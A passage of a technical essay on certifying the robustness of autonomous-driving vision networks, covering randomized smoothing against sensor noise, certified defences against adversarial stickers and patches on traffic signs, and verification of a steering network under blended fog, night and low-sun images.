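Randomized smoothing cannot realistically certify an L2 ball large enough to contain the sensor noise. With 100,000 noisy copies, it can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, so a radius of 13.9 would require σ = 3.7. The added noise would then have a standard deviation of more than 900 grey levels, over three times the range from black to white.

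An L-infinity ball covers the noise in a frame only if its radius is at least as large as the largest of the 3.1 million errors. For independent Gaussian noise, this error is typically a little over five standard deviations, and a radius of six standard deviations covers all the noise in 99.4% of frames. For noise of 2 grey levels, this radius is 12 grey levels, or 0.047. A certificate of this size would cover sensor noise, but it would also have to cover images in which all values move by 12 grey levels in the most harmful pattern. Such a change has an L2 norm of 83, six times that of the noise.

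### Why random noise rarely reaches the boundary

An adversarial change moves the image straight towards the nearest wrong answer. Random noise moves it much further, but almost entirely sideways.

The toy network from the beginning, which compares the brightness of two rows of two pixels, has a flat boundary and an L2 radius of 10 grey levels. Independent noise of 5 grey levels per value takes the image outside the ball in 41% of draws. But the network's answer depends only on the difference between the row sums. The noise changes this difference by a standard deviation of 10, while the margin is 20, so the answer is wrong in 2.3% of draws.

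The same reasoning works for any number of pixels. If the boundary is a flat plane at distance R, the label depends only on how far the noise moves the image at right angles to the plane. For independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s per value, this movement is a single normal variable, also with standard deviation s. The probability of failure is therefore

Φ(−R/s)

The number of pixels does not appear in this formula, although it determines the norm of the noise.

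A radius of 0.17 is 43.4 grey levels. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels would have to move the image 21.7 standard deviations in one particular direction to cross a flat boundary at that distance, and the probability of this is about 10⁻¹⁰⁴. If one failure in a thousand is acceptable, the boundary need only be 3.09 standard deviations away, so a radius of 0.17 would tolerate noise of 14 grey levels, even though the norm of that noise is almost 600 times the radius.

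One failure in a thousand is not very strict for segmentation, because if every boundary were at exactly this distance, about a thousand of the million labels in each frame would be wrong. For one failure in a billion per label, the tolerable noise falls to 7.2 grey levels. Each pixel can also be mislabelled as any of 18 wrong classes, which can multiply the failure probability by up to 18. Even so, the noise in both examples is below 7.2 grey levels.

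### Is the boundary flat enough?

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for nearly flat boundaries, an image can move in a random direction about √d times the distance to the nearest boundary before its label changes. Here d is the number of pixel values, so √d is about 1,774 for a 1024 by 1024 colour image.

Their theorem limits how sharply the boundary may curve. For a single random direction and a boundary at distance 0.17, it requires a radius of curvature of at least 2.7 million on such an image, whereas the distance between an entirely black image and an entirely white one is 1,774. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a much less flat boundary may be enough for weak noise. Noise of 2 grey levels moves the image 13.9 sideways. Over that distance, a boundary that bends towards the image in every direction like a sphere of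 radius 570 would close the gap of 0.17.

Fawzi and colleagues tested a related prediction on four combinations of network and dataset, including two networks for ImageNet photographs. They searched within a random subset of directions for the smallest change that altered the label, and compared its size with the prediction for a flat boundary. On average, this size was within 10% of the prediction even when they allowed only a hundredth of all independent directions. For a 1024 by 1024 colour image, a hundredth is still more than 31,000 directions, whereas a noise draw has only one. The experiment supports the idea that boundaries are nearly flat but does not test a single random direction.

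Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested the formula with actual noise in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. For each image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. If the decision boundary were flat, that error would be 2.33 standard deviations of the noise from the image. For most of their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, the nearest error was close to this distance.

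The exception is a problem for certified networks. The CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images (adversarial training) deviated most from the formula. It tolerated less noise than its distance to the boundary would suggest, so Φ(−R/s) would underestimate its error rate. The effect was more extreme in a handwritten-digit network trained to resist small L-infinity changes. Its accuracy under strong Gaussian noise was 78%, compared with 97% for an ordinarily trained network.

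The formula is also too pessimistic if the true distance to the boundary is much larger than the certified radius, or if the boundary curves away from the image. The experiments support the formula as a rough guide at error rates around 1%. They provide no support for a figure like 10⁻¹⁰⁴, because no experiment could detect the small pockets of error that would dominate at such low rates.

### The vote is itself a noise test

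Randomized smoothing directly measures how random noise affects a network's output. When SegCertify labels a pixel at σ = 0.25, the pixel has kept that label on about 97 of 100 copies of the image with noise of 64 grey levels, 32 times the assumed camera noise. Massena and colleagues used noise of 51 grey levels in the run that certified 84.84% of pixels at radius 0.17.

These votes require no assumption about the shape of the boundary. For sensor noise, σ and the vote share p are more informative than the radius calculated from them, because the radius of 0.17 alone does not show how much noise the network withstood.

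However, the votes measure performance at only one noise level. They do not rule out a network that works with 64 grey levels of noise but fails at 2, although that would be strange. A contrived example shows that the certificate does not rule it out either.

Suppose the underlying network correctly labels every image within an L2 distance of 443.52 from one stored image and mislabels all others. On a 1024 by 1024 image, smoothing noise with σ = 0.25 has a norm of about 443.41, with a standard deviation of 0.18. About 75% of noisy copies of the stored image therefore get the correct label, and the formula certifies a radius of 0.17. Camera noise of 2 grey levels moves the image by 13.9. The smoothing noise is almost exactly at right angles to this movement, so by Pythagoras the noisy copies are now √(443.41² + 13.9²) = 443.62 from the stored image. Only 29% of them get the correct label,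 so the smoothed network mislabels practically every frame.

In this example, the certificate is valid and the stored image has a good vote, yet ordinary camera noise makes the network fail almost every time. A radius of 0.17 around one clean image therefore proves nothing about noise of 2 grey levels unless something else is known about the network. Nobody would expect a trained network to behave like the one in this example.

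### A proof from radii on noisy images

We still need to know how large the certified radius remains after noise has changed the image. In the contrived example, it drops to zero on almost every noisy frame. If the radius instead stays large on at least half of the noisy frames, a theorem about Gaussian noise gives an upper limit on the probability of failure.

The theorem is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues applied to networks but not to certificates. Let E be the set of images that a network labels wrongly, and let µ be the probability that a noisy image falls into E. Under the inequality, the median distance from a noisy image to E is at most −s · Φ⁻¹(µ). The median equals this limit when the boundary of E is flat. When Ford and colleagues attacked 1,000 noisy versions of each test image, the median distances for all five networks were close to the limit.

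The inequality can be turned round to give a guarantee. Add noise to a scene many times, compute the certified radius for each noisy image, and record zero whenever the label is wrong or the network abstains. Let m be the median of these radii, and suppose m is above zero. A valid certified radius never exceeds the distance to E, so the median distance is at least m. Combining this with the inequality gives m ≤ −s · Φ⁻¹(µ), and solving for µ gives

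µ ≤ Φ(−m/s)

This is the same formula as for a flat boundary, but here it is an upper limit for a boundary of any shape. It holds for any network with valid L2 certificates, including smoothed and Lipschitz-constrained networks. For a smoothed network, it applies to the ideal vote over infinitely many copies and doesn't include the sampling errors of a real vote.

In both types of network, the value of the radius formula can change by no more than the distance the image moves. Gaussian noise rarely makes such a quantity deviate from its median by more than a few times s, even in millions of dimensions, which is intuitively why the number of pixels does not matter.

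Checking the median takes few noisy images. If fewer than half of all noisy images had a radius of at least 0.17, the chance of ten such radii in a row would be below 1 in 1,000. To check all 1,048,576 pixels of an image at once with the same confidence, 30 noisy images are enough for the pixels that pass every time. SegCertify takes about a minute per image, so this would take half an hour per scene.

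The computation would take seconds with a Lipschitz-constrained network, but the published certificates for such networks mostly concern the image as a whole. E can then be the set of images on which pixel accuracy falls below, say, 77%. If at least half of the noisy images have a certified accuracy of 77% or more at radius 0.17, the probability that accuracy on a noisy frame falls below 77% is at most Φ(−0.17/s), though this bound doesn't identify which pixels are wrong.

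An alternative is to run the network on noisy images and count its errors. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measured robustness this way on tables of medical data and on handwritten digits. This method needs no certificates, but it takes too many draws to establish very low failure rates. After 3,000 draws without an error, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in a billion would take three billion draws. With certificates, 30 draws can support a much lower rate, although the small sample still limits confidence in the conclusion.

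Published results already contain some of this evidence, because each Cityscapes photograph includes the noise of the camera that took it. For each pixel of a scene, SegCertify would certify the correct label at radius 0.17 in some share of all possible frames. The result of 84.84% estimates the average of this share over pixels. The average could not be that high if the share were below one half for more than about 30% of pixels, so at least 70% have a median radius of 0.17 or more, apart from sampling error over the 100 test images. If the camera noise were independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, the bound for these pixels would be 10⁻¹⁰⁴, the value that the flat-boundary formula gave as an estimate, and the other 30% would have no bound.

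### Noise that is not independent

The proof assumes Gaussian noise that is independent in each value and equally strong everywhere. It extends to uneven or correlated Gaussian noise if s is replaced by the standard deviation along the direction in which the noise is strongest. For independent noise of uneven strength, that is the standard deviation of the noisiest value in the image. Correlated noise can be much stronger along one direction than in any single value, because many small errors add up.

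| Noise in a 1024 by 1024 image | Per value, grey levels | Strongest direction, grey levels | Bound for a median radius of 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent in each value | 2 | 2 | 10⁻¹⁰⁴ |
| The same noise after demosaicing by averaging | 1.5 | 4 | 10⁻²⁷ |
| A separate random offset for each row | 0.5 | 28 | 6% |
| One random offset for the whole frame | 0.1 | 177 | 40% |

Demosaicing reduces the average noise but doubles the noise in the strongest direction. The sensor measures red at only one pixel in four, so when all red measurements are too high together, the error spreads to four times as many values and its L2 norm doubles. The bound is still very small, but offsets that affect whole rows or the whole frame weaken it much more than demosaicing does. EMVA gives separate figures for variation between rows and corrects for noise that makes all pixels fluctuate together.

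Almost any network would ignore a brightness fluctuation of a tenth of a grey level, but the L2 certificate cannot prove this, because a uniform shift of 0.1 grey levels already has a norm of 0.7. A bound of 40% therefore does not mean that a network fails in 40% of frames with such a fluctuation. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the earlier analysis to correlated Gaussian noise and quantization noise, but its results also depend on the distance to the boundary and are not guarantees for a particular driving network.

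Shot noise is only approximately Gaussian. The approximation is good at 5,000 electrons but worse at very low counts, where the distribution is skewed. It is least reliable for extreme deviations, which determine probabilities such as 10⁻²⁷.

The proof can include smooth processing steps. For example, a tone curve whose slope never exceeds 3 can at most triple the noise in any direction. Rounding and JPEG compression have no such limit, because an arbitrarily small change can push a value to the next level.

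Compression can also matter in practice. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise, using photographs with the strongest noise in a standard benchmark. It labelled 57% correctly when they added the noise directly but 10% on the benchmark's published JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Averaged over five noise strengths, training on noise raised accuracy from 40% to 67% without compression, but only from 37% to 40% with it. The benchmark's noise is strong and its pictures are not street scenes, so these figures do not predict how much accuracy a network would lose on a driving camera's images. They do show that a network that does well under independent Gaussian noise, which is all the vote in randomized smoothing measures, may do worse under the same noise once a camera has compressed the image.

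## Stickers and adversarial patches

Sensor noise changes every pixel value slightly, whereas a sticker on a traffic sign can completely change the few pixels it covers and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Researchers call a sticker an adversarial patch if its pattern was designed to mislead a network.

### A 10 cm sticker at 20 metres

If a camera has a focal length of f pixels, an object of width s at distance d appears f · s / d pixels wide. The Cityscapes camera has a focal length of about 2,260 pixels, so a 10 cm sticker 20 m away has a width of

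2,260 × 0.1 / 20 = 11.3 pixels

The sticker covers at least 10 by 10 whole pixels, or 300 pixel values, regardless of how it lines up with the pixel grid. Changing them all from black to white has an L2 norm of √300 = 17.3, about a hundred times the radius of 0.17 from the street-scene certificates. Real stickers have less contrast, but white paper on red paint (channel values 200, 30 and 40) still gives a norm of 12.4, or 73 times the radius.

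The table includes the partly covered pixels at the sticker's edges, so its norms are slightly higher. The norms are for a stop sign 75 cm across.

| Distance | Width of the sign in pixels | Width of the sticker in pixels | L2 norm, black to white | Multiple of a radius of 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 42 | 5.7 | 9.8 | 58 |
| 20 m | 85 | 11.3 | 19.6 | 115 |
| 10 m | 170 | 22.6 | 39 | 230 |
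| 5 m | 339 | 45 | 78 | 461 |

For the 10 by 10 region to stay within a radius of 0.17, the sticker could differ from the paint by at most 2.5 grey levels in every value, hardly more than the camera's noise. The black-to-white sticker would fit within the radius only from about 720 m away, where the whole sign is little more than two pixels wide.

A larger norm ball would not solve the problem either. In the L-infinity norm, the sticker is a change of 255 grey levels. A ball of that radius contains every possible image, so only a network that always gives the same answer could be certified at that radius. In the L2 norm, randomized smoothing can certify a radius of 17.3 only with noise of more than 1,100 grey levels.

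The argument that noise moves an image mostly along the decision boundary rather than toward it does not apply here, since an attacker chooses the pattern on the sticker. The argument would be weak even for a random pattern. A pattern of half black and half white pixels has a standard deviation of 128 grey levels. If the network's answer depends only on the pixels under the sticker and the boundary is flat, a distance of 0.17 allows a failure probability of about 37%.

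### Stickers on real signs

In the best-known physical experiment, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put stickers on a stop sign, and a network classified it as a speed limit 45 sign. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) uses this as its first example of the threat, along with another stop sign whose stickers hid it from object detectors.

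Results like these depend heavily on the network. Many attack papers report success against the same two sign classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, named after collections of American and German signs. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) compared them with general-purpose image networks trained for the same task and found that these two were significantly easier to fool.

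How dangerous patches appear depends on how realistic the test is. *REAP* (2023) is a benchmark of more than 14,000 traffic signs in real street photographs. For each sign, it supplies the geometry and lighting needed to insert a digital patch as it would look on the actual sign. In these tests, patches appeared less dangerous than earlier work had suggested, and an attack's success in a simpler simulation did not predict its success in the realistic one.

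*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving. The signs were printed and were made without access to the system's inner workings. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) measured attacks on commercial sign recognition on a larger scale. Some existing attacks succeeded 100% of the time against particular functions of particular systems, but they did not work on others, and the overall success rate was much lower than academic results had suggested.

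They identify "spatial memorization" as a likely reason. Once a system with this design detects a sign, it remembers the sign and its location. Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 90% of frames and the sign is in view for 30 frames. If the frames were independent, the chance that the system never detects the sign would be 0.9³⁰, or 4%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure would be higher, but it could still be far below 90%. The same memory can help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. A pattern that works in only 10% of frames would have a 96% chance of registering at least once, again assuming independence.

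The physical evidence doesn't justify ignoring stickers, though it also doesn't show that any sticker will fool any car. A patch that fails against one system may work every time against another, so testing against a handful of known patches is a poor substitute for proof.

### Limiting the area instead of the grey levels

A patch certificate covers every image that differs from the original only within one region of a stated size, wherever that region lies and however much its pixels change. It therefore covers mud or a dead leaf as well as a printed pattern.

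Xiang and colleagues note that most of these certificates assume a single small patch, covering for example 2% of the image. The physical size of that patch depends on which image the network receives. If a detector cuts out a square around the 75 cm stop sign and passes it to a classifier, 2% of that square is a patch 10.6 cm wide, almost exactly the width of the sticker in the example. The patch still covers 2% as the car approaches, because the cut-out grows with the sign.

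On a full Cityscapes frame, a patch covering 2% of the area is a square of 205 by 205 pixels, the size of a 1.8 m board 20 m away. The 10 cm sticker covers 0.006% of the frame at that distance. Certifying a model against 2% patches therefore requires much more than protection from stickers, and for some objects it is impossible. A pedestrian 1.75 m tall and half a metre wide is 198 by 57 pixels at 20 m, so the patch can hide the person completely.

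### Voting on pieces of the image

The first patch certificate, from 2019, used bound propagation. According to Xiang and colleagues, the method required an extremely large amount of computation for training and could not scale to images like those in ImageNet. Most later methods give the network only small pieces of the image at a time, so that a patch can affect only some of its predictions.

For example, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers 2% of a 224 by 224 image. The defense cuts out a vertical band 19 columns wide starting at each of the 224 columns, wrapping around at the edge. The network classifies each band separately, and each classification counts as one vote. The patch can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands. In the worst case it switches 50 votes from the correct label to the runner-up, so the patch cannot change the answer if the correct label leads by more than 100 votes. If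 the vote is 150 to 40, the attacker can narrow it to 100 to 90 at most.

Narrower bands limit the attacker further but also give the network less of the image to work with. In this example, each band contains about 8% of the image. Xiang and colleagues put the ordinary accuracy of such methods on ImageNet at around 50–70%, compared with more than 80% for the best undefended networks. The methods' certified accuracy cannot exceed their ordinary accuracy.

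### Covering the patch

Masking avoids most of this loss by giving the network nearly the whole image. The program blanks out one region at a time, using masks positioned so that any permitted patch lies entirely under at least one. For the 32 by 32 patch, 36 overlapping masks in six rows of six are enough, each 64 by 64 pixels.

The simplest use of the masks is to detect an attack. If the network gives the same label under all 36 masks, the program outputs that label. Otherwise, it raises an alarm. Suppose the network labels the clean image correctly under every mask, and an attacker then adds a patch that one of the masks covers completely. Under that mask, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the network still gives the correct label, and the 36 answers cannot all agree on a wrong one. But the attacker can still trigger the alarm at will, which is also a problem if it leaves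 a car without a label for a stop sign.

PatchCleanser, a defence from 2021, recovers the label with a second round of masks. If the masked images from the first round get different labels, it takes each image with a minority label and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. It returns the minority label only if the second mask never changes it. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

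The certificate requires the network to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The proof follows from comparing two cases:

- If the first mask covers the patch, nothing of the attack remains. The label is correct, and no second mask changes it.
- If the first mask leaves part of the patch visible and the label is wrong, one of the second masks covers the patch. The image then looks the same as the clean image under those two masks, so the label switches to the correct one and the program rejects the wrong one.

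The second round therefore rejects every wrong label and always keeps a correct one if its mask covers the patch. The proof does not depend on the patch's appearance or the network's internal workings.

With 36 masks, certifying one image means checking 666 single masks and pairs of masks. Each mask hides 8% of the image, and a pair can hide 16%, so the method suits images with one large object. Xiang and colleagues report that PatchCleanser lowers ordinary accuracy on ImageNet by only about one percentage point. It is the only defence in their comparison rated "high" on both certified and ordinary accuracy. They estimate that the best defences need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended network, which they think may be an obstacle to real-time use in cars.

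They also say that patch defences can handle large images, in "huge contrast" to work on norm balls. That seems overstated, since randomized smoothing had produced L2 certificates for full-resolution ImageNet in 2019 and for Cityscapes in 2021. But a patch certificate allows far larger changes, and the masking proof works without any special training of the network.

Certified accuracy for patches is a statistic about a test set, because the check requires each clean image and its true label. On the road, the camera may deliver an image that already contains the patch, and there is no clean version to check. By contrast, a program can compute a randomized smoothing radius for whatever image arrives.

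### Detectors and label maps

Driving cameras are mostly used to find objects or label every pixel, and both tasks are harder to protect than classifying a single sign. ObjectSeeker, from 2022, uses masking to defend against patches that hide objects from a detector. Its masks can remove a patch without prior knowledge of its shape or size. For instance, the program can cut the image along a line and blank out one side, which removes any patch lying wholly on that side. If the detector finds a pedestrian in the other part, the program can keep that detection even when the full image yields none.

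Xiang and colleagues rate ObjectSeeker's certified performance as medium to high and report that the defense lowers ordinary performance by about one percentage point. Its guarantee covers patches that hide objects, but not patches that make the detector report a pedestrian on an empty road. Braking for a pedestrian who isn't there could also cause an accident.

Demasked Smoothing, which Yatsura and colleagues published in 2022, was the first certified patch defence for segmentation. It makes several versions of the image with different parts masked, fills the gaps with plausible content from another network, and segments each version. At each pixel, it then checks whether the labels agree to detect an attack, or takes a vote to recover the label. For example, if a patch can affect at most two of five versions, a pixel with five matching votes keeps its label because at least three votes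 stay the same.

Xiang and colleagues' comparison of defences rates this method "low" on both certified and ordinary performance and lists its computation as "large". They also say that its published ordinary performance is too favourable, because it does not count false alarms on clean images as errors. Patch certificates are therefore weakest for segmentation, which is also the task of the Cityscapes L2 certificates. The patch and L2 results address different threats, since an L2 radius of 0.17 does not cover even one sticker.

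### A patch with two inputs

The cctsdb_yolo task in VNN-COMP, an annual contest between programs that verify neural networks, appears to combine a traffic-sign detector with a patch. It is named after a Chinese traffic-sign dataset and a family of fast object detectors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists two networks of about 100,000 parameters, 39 problems and an "effective input dimension" of 2, meaning that only two input values vary. An ordinary certificate for a small colour image must allow thousands of values to vary at once.

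The organisers had not obtained a description of the task when they published their results, so the meaning of the two inputs has to be inferred. The task probably comes from *Benchmarking Formal Verification for Autonomous Driving in the Wild* (Luo, Ma and Han, 2023), which proposed a "patch-level disturbance" for testing object detectors. If so, the two inputs are most likely the horizontal and vertical position of a patch with fixed content, because a freely chosen colour would need three values and a freely chosen pattern on an 11 by 11 pixel sticker would need 363.

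If the inputs are the patch's position, a proof shows that one particular patch cannot cause the specified failure anywhere within the permitted range. That would help against a known sticker design, but an attacker could print a different one. The masking certificate is a much stronger guarantee because it holds for every pattern.

### Patches outside the certificate

A certificate for one patch does not cover two. The 2018 attack used several stickers, and treating them as one patch requires a region that encloses them all. For two 10 cm stickers, one at the top and one at the bottom of a 75 cm sign, the enclosing strip covers 13% of the square around the sign. PatchCleanser's proof also works for two patches if a pair of masks replaces each single mask, but the number of mask combinations rises from 666 to 66,711, and four masks together can hide a third of the image.

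A larger sticker causes a similar problem. A 20 cm sticker covers 7% of the cut-out sign. With 36 masks in a 224 by 224 image, each mask must be 87 pixels wide, and two of them can hide 30% of the picture. The network may have to tell a stop sign from other signs when most of the lettering is hidden. If it fails for even one pair of masks, the image can't be certified.

A patch also fills more of the full frame as the car approaches, which Xiang and colleagues list as an open problem. A poster 2 m wide and 1 m high covers 1.2% of a Cityscapes frame at 20 m and 4.9% at 10 m. It exceeds a 2% limit once the car is within about 16 m and has less time to react. Such objects are a realistic concern. *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) studied attacks that use billboards and printed patches against driving networks,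 and Xiang and colleagues mention an attack on lane detection that uses a dirty patch on the road.

Other changes cover the whole sign. The altered speed limit signs of 2019 were complete printed signs, so a patch certificate would have to allow changes to the entire sign, leaving nothing from which to read the speed limit. A norm ball is no better suited to such a sign if the print changes thousands of pixel values by several grey levels each.

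A small sticker can change more of the image than it covers once the camera has processed it. JPEG compression can spread a change in one pixel over the whole 8 by 8 block containing it. The sticker at 20 m is 11.3 pixels wide and can touch three blocks in each direction, so the changed region may measure 24 by 24 pixels, about four and a half times the sticker's area. The size limit in the certificate has to allow for this spread. A bright object large enough to alter the automatic exposure changes the brightness of the whole frame, so no mask can cover the change.

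## Fog, night and low sun

Weather and light change nearly the whole image, unlike a sticker, which changes only a small part. Brightening a 1024 by 1024 colour image by one grey level is a change no driver would notice, but its L2 norm is 7.0, about 40 times the radius of 0.17 from the street-scene certificates. Darkening the image by 60 grey levels, as dusk might, gives a norm of 417, about 2,500 times the radius.

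A change this large can leave the answer the same. The toy network from the beginning compares the two rows of a four-value image and has an L2 radius of 10 grey levels. Adding 50 to every value is a change with a norm of 100, but the bottom row is still brighter. White haze of 80% turns the values 100, 110, 110 and 120 into 224, 226, 226 and 228. That change has a norm of 232, and the answer is still "bottom", although the margin falls from 20 to 4.

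Suppose a second network outputs "day" if the average brightness is above 100 and "night" otherwise. The average here is 110, so the network's L2 radius is 20 grey levels, twice that of the first network. But darkening every value by 10 grey levels is enough to change the output, so the second network is less robust to fading light than the first, despite its larger radius.

A proof about weather must cover a set of images that represents the effects of weather. Researchers define this set with a parametric perturbation set, which describes the changed images by a few physical quantities, such as fog strength, instead of by their distance from the original image.

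### A blend between two rendered images

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied this idea to small networks that steer a simulated car directly from its camera image. They used a highway and an urban arterial with tighter corners, both from the open-source driving simulator CARLA. For each road they trained one network on clear images only and another on a mixture of clear, fog, night and low-sun images. The car drove at a constant 20 mph, and the network controlled only the steering.

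At regular positions along the road, they rendered a clear image and a degraded one from exactly the same camera position. The images in between are straight blends with a strength s from 0 to 1:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_degraded − x_clear)

If a pixel value is 120 in clear weather and 200 in fog, it is 160 at s = 0.5. The smallest networks take 7,056 pixel values as input, but all of them depend on s, so the verifier has only one unknown.

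The verifier uses bound propagation to turn a range of strengths into an interval of possible steering values. The interval loosens as the range widens, so Ghalan and colleagues divide the strengths into 16 sub-intervals, bound each one separately and take the worst result. With only four sub-intervals, the bound in one case was 1.07 times the permitted limit.

The method needs a simulator because two real drives never produce images from identical positions. Ghalan and colleagues considered a dataset of real photographs that paired each bad-weather view with a clear one, but the pairs also differed in viewpoint and scene content. They left out rain because the CARLA simulator renders it partly at random, and a blend of two images cannot represent that randomness.

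### From a lane margin to a steering limit

The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, including its mirrors. A centred car therefore has (3.5 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 m to spare on each side. A constant steering error Δδ turns the car steadily away from its course, and the sideways offset grows with the square of the time T:

offset = v² · T² · Δδ / (2L)

Here v is the speed, 8.94 m/s, and L is the wheelbase, 3.005 m. Ghalan and colleagues set T to 1.85 seconds, the time they assume an error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves its lane. An offset of 0.668 m then corresponds to a steering error of 0.84 degrees. The network outputs steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, so the limit is 0.0120.

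They estimated T from the highway drives and reused it on the arterial. The limit depends on the square of T, so an error in T matters, but the highway verdicts stay the same over a 1.7-fold range of T.

This limit applies to the difference between the network's steering on the blended image and on the clear one, averaged over every position in the lap. The blending strength may differ from position to position, and the network passes if no combination of strengths can push the average beyond the limit.

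The first version of the certificate used the worst single frame, but it rejected networks that drove cleanly. Averaging over positions avoids this problem but can hide large errors. The arterial lap has 133 positions, spaced 1.6 seconds of driving apart. Suppose the steering error is five times the limit, always to the left, at ten positions in a row. By the formula above, the car would leave its lane in less than a second, but these ten positions add only 50/133, or 0.38 of the limit, to the average. A certificate of this kind therefore doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane, and its usefulness depends on how well it agrees with actual drives.

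With ten strengths at each of 133 positions, running the network on 1,330 images would find the worst combination. The average has a separate term for each position, so the worst combination takes the worst strength at each one. Ghalan and colleagues point out that there are 10¹³³ combinations, too many to drive or sample, but this makes testing look harder than it is. The proof also covers all the strengths between those ten, which the test does not.

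### Results on the two roads

The table gives the greatest distance between the car and the centre of its lane, where the limit is 0.67 m.

| Network | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained on clear | 0.28 m, certified | 0.40 m, certified | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Highway, trained on mixture | 0.12 m, certified | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
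| Arterial, trained on clear | 0.42 m, certified | left lane, refused | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Arterial, trained on mixture | 0.40 m, certified | 0.59 m, refused | 0.30 m, refused | 0.67 m, certified |

Ghalan and colleagues call the four certificates for clear weather vacuous. The method measures deviation from the clear image, so in clear weather the deviation is zero by definition. The other certificates share part of this weakness. They compare the network only with itself, so a network that made the same steering error in every condition would receive all of them.

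In ten of the other twelve cases, the certification result matches what happened on the drive. The method certified none of the five networks that left the lane and five of the seven that stayed in it. All six highway cases match, but T came from highway drives, so the arterial, where four of six match, is the more independent test.

At full strength, the arterial network trained only on clear images had an average deviation of 0.69 of the limit in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so it would have passed a check at full strength alone in both conditions. The deviation was largest at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the limit in fog at s = 0.41 and 1.87 times the limit in low sun at s = 0.60. The car left its lane on every lap in both conditions, which Ghalan and colleagues attribute to the intermediate strengths.

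However, the car drove those laps at full strength and never received an image at s = 0.41 or 0.60, so the failures at those intermediate strengths can't have caused it to leave its lane. It left the lane at full strength, where its average deviation was within the limit. The same seems to have happened in low sun on the highway, where the deviation was within the limit at every strength but the car still left the lane when driven by the network trained on clear images. Refusing a certificate was still right in all three cases.

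Averaging over the lap may have hidden a short, large error. The limit is also generous because it allows the disturbance to use the full 0.668 m. In clear weather, the arterial network was up to 0.42 m off centre, which leaves 0.25 m. A limit based on that distance would be 37% of the published one, and the fog deviation of 0.69 would exceed it even at full strength.

The failures at intermediate strengths are still predictions, since Ghalan and colleagues have not yet driven the car under those conditions. The fog result is marginal, because the deviation at s = 0.41 would be within the limit if T were 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85. The low-sun result is firmer, and T would have to be below about 1.35 seconds to reverse it.

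### The clean drives that failed the proof

The arterial network trained on the mixture stayed in its lane in fog and at night, but the method could not certify it for either condition. Its deviation stays within the limit at any single strength, but if the strength can change from one position to the next, the deviation reaches 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. These figures come from actual combinations of images, so even a verifier with tighter bounds could not certify the network for the same set.

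The set may be too demanding because it allows the strength to jump between clear and dense every 14 m, in whatever pattern most disturbs the steering. Some variation is realistic, since fog comes in banks and street lighting varies along a road.

The refusal still looks sensible for fog, where the car came within about 7 cm of the lane edge. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more networks on the mixture and drove them for 83 laps against a stricter standard. None passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it.

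The case for refusing a certificate at night is weaker, because the car stayed closer to the centre than it did in clear weather. The network received a certificate for low sun even though it used the entire margin. A certificate under this method therefore doesn't show which drive had the most margin left.

### Half a blend is not thinner fog

Fog hides distant objects more than near ones. In the standard model, named after Koschmieder, a share e^(−βd) of an object's light reaches a camera at distance d, and the fog's own colour fills in the rest. The density of the fog determines β. Blending a clear image with a foggy one instead gives the object a share of

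1 − s · (1 − e^(−βd))

The table compares the two for a dense fog with β = 0.03 per metre, assuming that pixel values are proportional to light.

| Distance | Dense fog | Blend at s = 0.5 | Fog of half the density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 87% | 86% |
| 50 m | 22% | 61% | 47% |
| 100 m | 5% | 52% | 22% |
| 200 m | 0.2% | 50% | 5% |

Near the car, the blend and the thinner fog are almost the same. Further away, the blend still leaves at least half the contrast, whereas real fog eventually hides everything. Matching the thinner fog requires a strength of s = 0.54 at 10 m and 0.82 at 100 m, so no single strength reproduces the whole scene.

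The difference between the blend and real fog may be small for a slow car whose network sees a tight crop of the road ahead. It would matter more for a network that has to find a pedestrian 100 m away, because the pedestrian would be much easier to see in the blend than in real fog.

Ghalan and colleagues tried the Koschmieder model and rejected it. It matched CARLA's fog fairly well in the road area, with an R² of 0.848 (1 would be a perfect fit), but the networks reacted far more strongly to it than to the rendered fog. That is a good reason to prefer rendered images, and the blends should have to pass the same test. One could render fog of intermediate density from the same camera positions and compare the steering. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the network that failed on the blended image at s = 0.41 would also fail in thinner fog.

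Low sun raises a similar problem. In CARLA's version, the terrain puts the whole road in shadow, and the blend fades this shadow in evenly. As the real sun sinks, the edge of the shadow moves across the road. The blend contains no images with this edge, which a network could mistake for a lane marking.

### Could a norm ball cover the night?

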